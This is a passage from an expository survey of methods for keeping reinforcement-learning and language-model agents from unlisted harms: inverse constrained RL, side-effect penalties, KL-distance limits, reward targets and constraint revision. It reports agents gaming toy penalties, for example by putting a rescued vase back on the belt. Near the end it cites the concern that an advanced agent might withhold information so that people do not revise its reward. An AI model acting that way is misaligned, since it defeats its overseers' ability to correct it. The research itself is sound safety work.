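A designer can infer constraints from examples of safe behaviour instead of listing them. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) assume that the designer knows the task's reward but not what the agent should avoid. In their example, two bridges lead to the goal, and an expert takes the longer route because there is a lion on the shorter one. The agent's simulator contains no lion, but the agent can infer from the expert's detour that something is wrong with the shorter route.

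The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the constraints inferred so far.
2. Train a classifier to mark what this policy does and the expert does not.
3. Treat the marked behaviour as costly, and train the policy again.

An extra training term penalizes the classifier for forbidding more than necessary. If a human courier always took route C, the robot would begin with A, and the classifier would mark the square as forbidden. The robot would then switch to B, and the classifier would mark the pavement too. The method would find both harmful substitutes in turn, without anyone having named either harm.

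Anwar and colleagues tested this on a small racetrack similar to the Boat Race puzzle. An ordinary agent stepped back and forth on one tile, but an agent given the inferred constraints drove around the track as the expert did. They also inferred a forbidden area from a four-legged robot's behaviour, then applied it to a robot of a different shape and to one with two disabled legs. Both new robots performed as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints.

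This method can miss displaced harm if the expert gives the demonstrations before the designer tightens the limit. If the courier works under a loose collision limit and always takes A, the robot also takes A and the classifier has nothing to correct. When the designer later tightens the limit, the robot may switch to the pavement, and the classifier will not have learned from the demonstrations to rule that out. Designers should therefore collect demonstrations from people working under the tighter limit.

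The method also assumes that the expert's reason for avoiding something applies to the agent, which may not hold if, for example, a courier avoids the square because of a bad knee. The experiments covered only strict prohibitions in predictable environments. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to unpredictable environments and graded penalties, so that an agent might break a speed limit in an emergency. But graded penalties also mean that an agent can break a constraint when nobody wants it to.

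*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes SafeQIL, a more recent method that uses no explicit constraints. A classifier estimates how much each state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward. Training also discourages the agent from assigning a higher value to an unfamiliar state than to a comparable one from the demonstrations.

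The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations with no safety cost for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with SAC, a standard learning algorithm run here without constraints, and with VICRL, a later version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the average reward and cost per episode.

| Task | SAC, no constraints | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
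| Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL was trained without access to the costs, so all of these harms were unlisted for it. They still fell by 30% to 92%, which is good evidence that a restraint can reduce harms nobody has named. But the remaining costs were all above the usual limit of 25, and the agents lost most of the reward on all four tasks.

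On the Push task, the human earned five times as much reward as the unconstrained agent and caused no harm. A safe and productive policy therefore existed, but the agents failed to learn it from 40 examples, so safety alone does not explain the reward they lost. The results come from only three training runs per method, and the harm SafeQIL caused on Button varied enormously between runs.

The classifier can use only the information included in the state. If the robot's sensors do not detect noise, the classifier cannot distinguish a loud trip from a quiet one.

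### Penalising every side effect

Another general restraint penalises the agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r − β × d(s, s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline for comparison and d measures how far apart they are. The weight β sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a change. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and a poor choice of either can produce new harm.

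Relative reachability measures how much an agent's actions have reduced its options. For every possible state, it compares how easily the agent could get there from the baseline and from the current state, then averages the losses and ignores any gains. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the penalty is large. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable and increases the penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

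Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, and the agent must reach its goal without taking the dish. In another, the agent earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. In a third, the agent must push a box out of the way without trapping the box in a corner. The table shows how agents behaved under the discounted relative reachability penalty, which also counts the time needed to reach a state.

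| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | usually leaves it | rescues it | traps it |
| The state at the start | takes it off the belt | rescues it | avoids the corner |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | leaves it | rescues it, then puts it back | avoids the corner |
| What would have happened if the agent had skipped its last action | leaves it | rescues it | avoids the corner |

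The agent stops the customer from eating the sushi when the baseline is the starting state, because eating it is an irreversible change. When the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In both cases, penalising one kind of change caused a harm that the unpenalised agent mostly avoided. This is displacement, although it came from adding a penalty in a toy world rather than from tightening a limit.

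The sushi result also shows that slight pressure may be enough to displace harm. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish, so even a small penalty can determine whether it does.

The last baseline avoided all three problems, but it has others. If an agent is driving on a winding road, skipping an action would cause a crash. The agent can therefore spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds.

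*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out a further difficulty with this baseline. An agent that leaves the front door open may let in wind that knocks over a vase. People would want it to close the door behind it, but it has already received the penalty for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it. A baseline therefore has to discourage the agent from undoing its task while encouraging it to clean up after itself, a problem Lindner and colleagues regard as unsolved.

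They also argue that the measure still needs some notion of value. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes many details, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one does not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar objection using the example of the boxes and the vase. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, few people would want the agent to waste time protecting the vase, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

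The main objection to replacing a list of constraints with a general restraint is that the restraint needs a measure, and the measure can have gaps of its own. Without discounting, for example, relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes. A delivery robot that blocks a pavement for a minute leaves every future state reachable, so it would incur no penalty and could still avoid collisions by obstructing people instead.

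Recent tests of language-model agents have a similar gap. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that tests of side effects focus on actions that change something, such as deleting a file, and treat reading as a wasted step at worst. It studies cases where just reading something removes an option the agent will need later. An agent could avoid every change the older tests count and still do this kind of damage.

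### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models already apply a general restraint by penalizing a model, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. Chittepu and colleagues measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give each answer the same probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the same penalty with several constrained objectives, each with its own multiplier.

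A limit on this distance restricts every harm at once, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain a particular harm. With a limit of 0.02, that share can rise to at most 3.6%. A limit of 0.1 allows up to 8.1%, and a limit of 1 allows up to 36%. The guarantee assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts. It is also weak for rare harms, since even the 0.02 limit allows this one to become more than three times as common.

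A penalty on distance sets no such ceiling. In the covariance formula for language models, β cancelled out of the displacement rate. With a larger β, the developer needs a larger multiplier to reach the same cost limit. For small changes, the harm displaced per unit of cost removed stays the same if the answers have the same covariances. Only a firm limit on distance stops the displaced harm from growing, and it may prevent the developer from reaching the safety target.

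The chemistry question shows the conflict. Two of the reference model's four equally likely answers were dangerous, and one of the two safe answers was false. Removing all the dangerous answers requires a distance of at least 0.69 and doubles the share of false answers from 25% to 50%. With a distance limit of 0.1, the dangerous share can fall only from 50% to 28%, and the smallest change that achieves this raises the false share to 36%. The limit reduces displacement because it restricts how much the developer can tighten.

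The reference model's own harms remain as well. Keeping close to a model that already makes false claims does nothing to remove them.

### Stopping when the reward is high enough

An agent turns to harmful substitutes because they recover lost reward, so a designer could ask for enough reward rather than the maximum. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to GPT-2, a small language model, which continued everyday conversations. One reward scored how similar its reply was to a human reply, and another scored how well it matched the human reply's intent. As training raised either score, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined.

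The turning points, called proxy points, became the targets. In the best version of the method, training keeps the model as close as possible to its starting behaviour while holding each reward at its target. Each reward's multiplier can become negative, so training pushes the reward down if it rises above its target. This version produced better replies than ordinary training with fixed reward weights, and it stayed stable when trained for three times as long.

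The targets have to be fairly accurate, since setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse. The best target for one reward also depended on the other, so choosing the targets separately worked less well than choosing them together. A designer who added a third reward might have to find all the targets again.

Suppose the delivery robot's collision limit is 0.1 and the designer asks for an average reward of exactly 6. The robot can achieve this by taking A on 20% of trips and C on the rest, which obstructs nobody, or by taking B on a third of trips and C on the rest. The target therefore cuts the greatest possible obstruction from 1 per trip to 0.33, though the designer has never mentioned pavements. The target reduces reward by 2 units, slightly more than the explicit limit of 0.2 obstructions did, and gives weaker protection. The designer still needs a trusted policy for the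 robot to stay close to in order to get the harmless mix of A and C.

Finding a target also requires some measure of what people really want. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic scores for the wording and variety of the replies, so a harm that those scores missed would not have affected the targets. They acknowledge that every method they tested has the weakness of needing access to a true measure, though they found good targets within a single training run by checking that measure occasionally.

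*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later rebuilt the method with a single reward model and clipped the multipliers to between −1 and 1. The original method used a smooth curve to keep them in that range, which left them too high for too long after the model had met its target. Clipping let them respond faster.

### Revising the constraints

Designers can also start with a short list of constraints and add to it as they watch the agent. This resembles planning to renegotiate a contract, and people usually design rewards this way. Dynalize automates the process for language models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that updating an incomplete objective can work if people revise it quickly enough.

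With the park route available, the delivery robot's designer would need two revisions. The designer would limit obstruction after residents complained about the pavement, then limit damage to the grass after the robot started driving through the park. No profitable harmful route would then remain. Revision ends here because the town has few routes. Finding harms this way is tolerable when pavements clear and grass grows back, but it would be a poor way to discover a harm that nobody can reverse.

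Lindner and colleagues warn that repeated revision is tedious and gives no guarantee about new situations. Testing in unusual conditions can find some gaps earlier. *LCO* (2026), which uses a language model to optimise constraints for agents, tested agents while making simulated tool calls fail more and more often. Its agent's rate of harmful side effects stayed low, while an ordinary agent was at greater risk overall. In another test, several agents competed to write the most engaging posts, which made the ordinary agent's harmful side effects worse.

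All revision depends on people noticing the harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an advanced agent which expects people to change its reward might withhold information to prevent them. Wang and Huang conjecture a less deliberate version of the problem, in which more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work that evaluators find harder to judge. Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in work of increasing complexity and measuring how many of them evaluators find.
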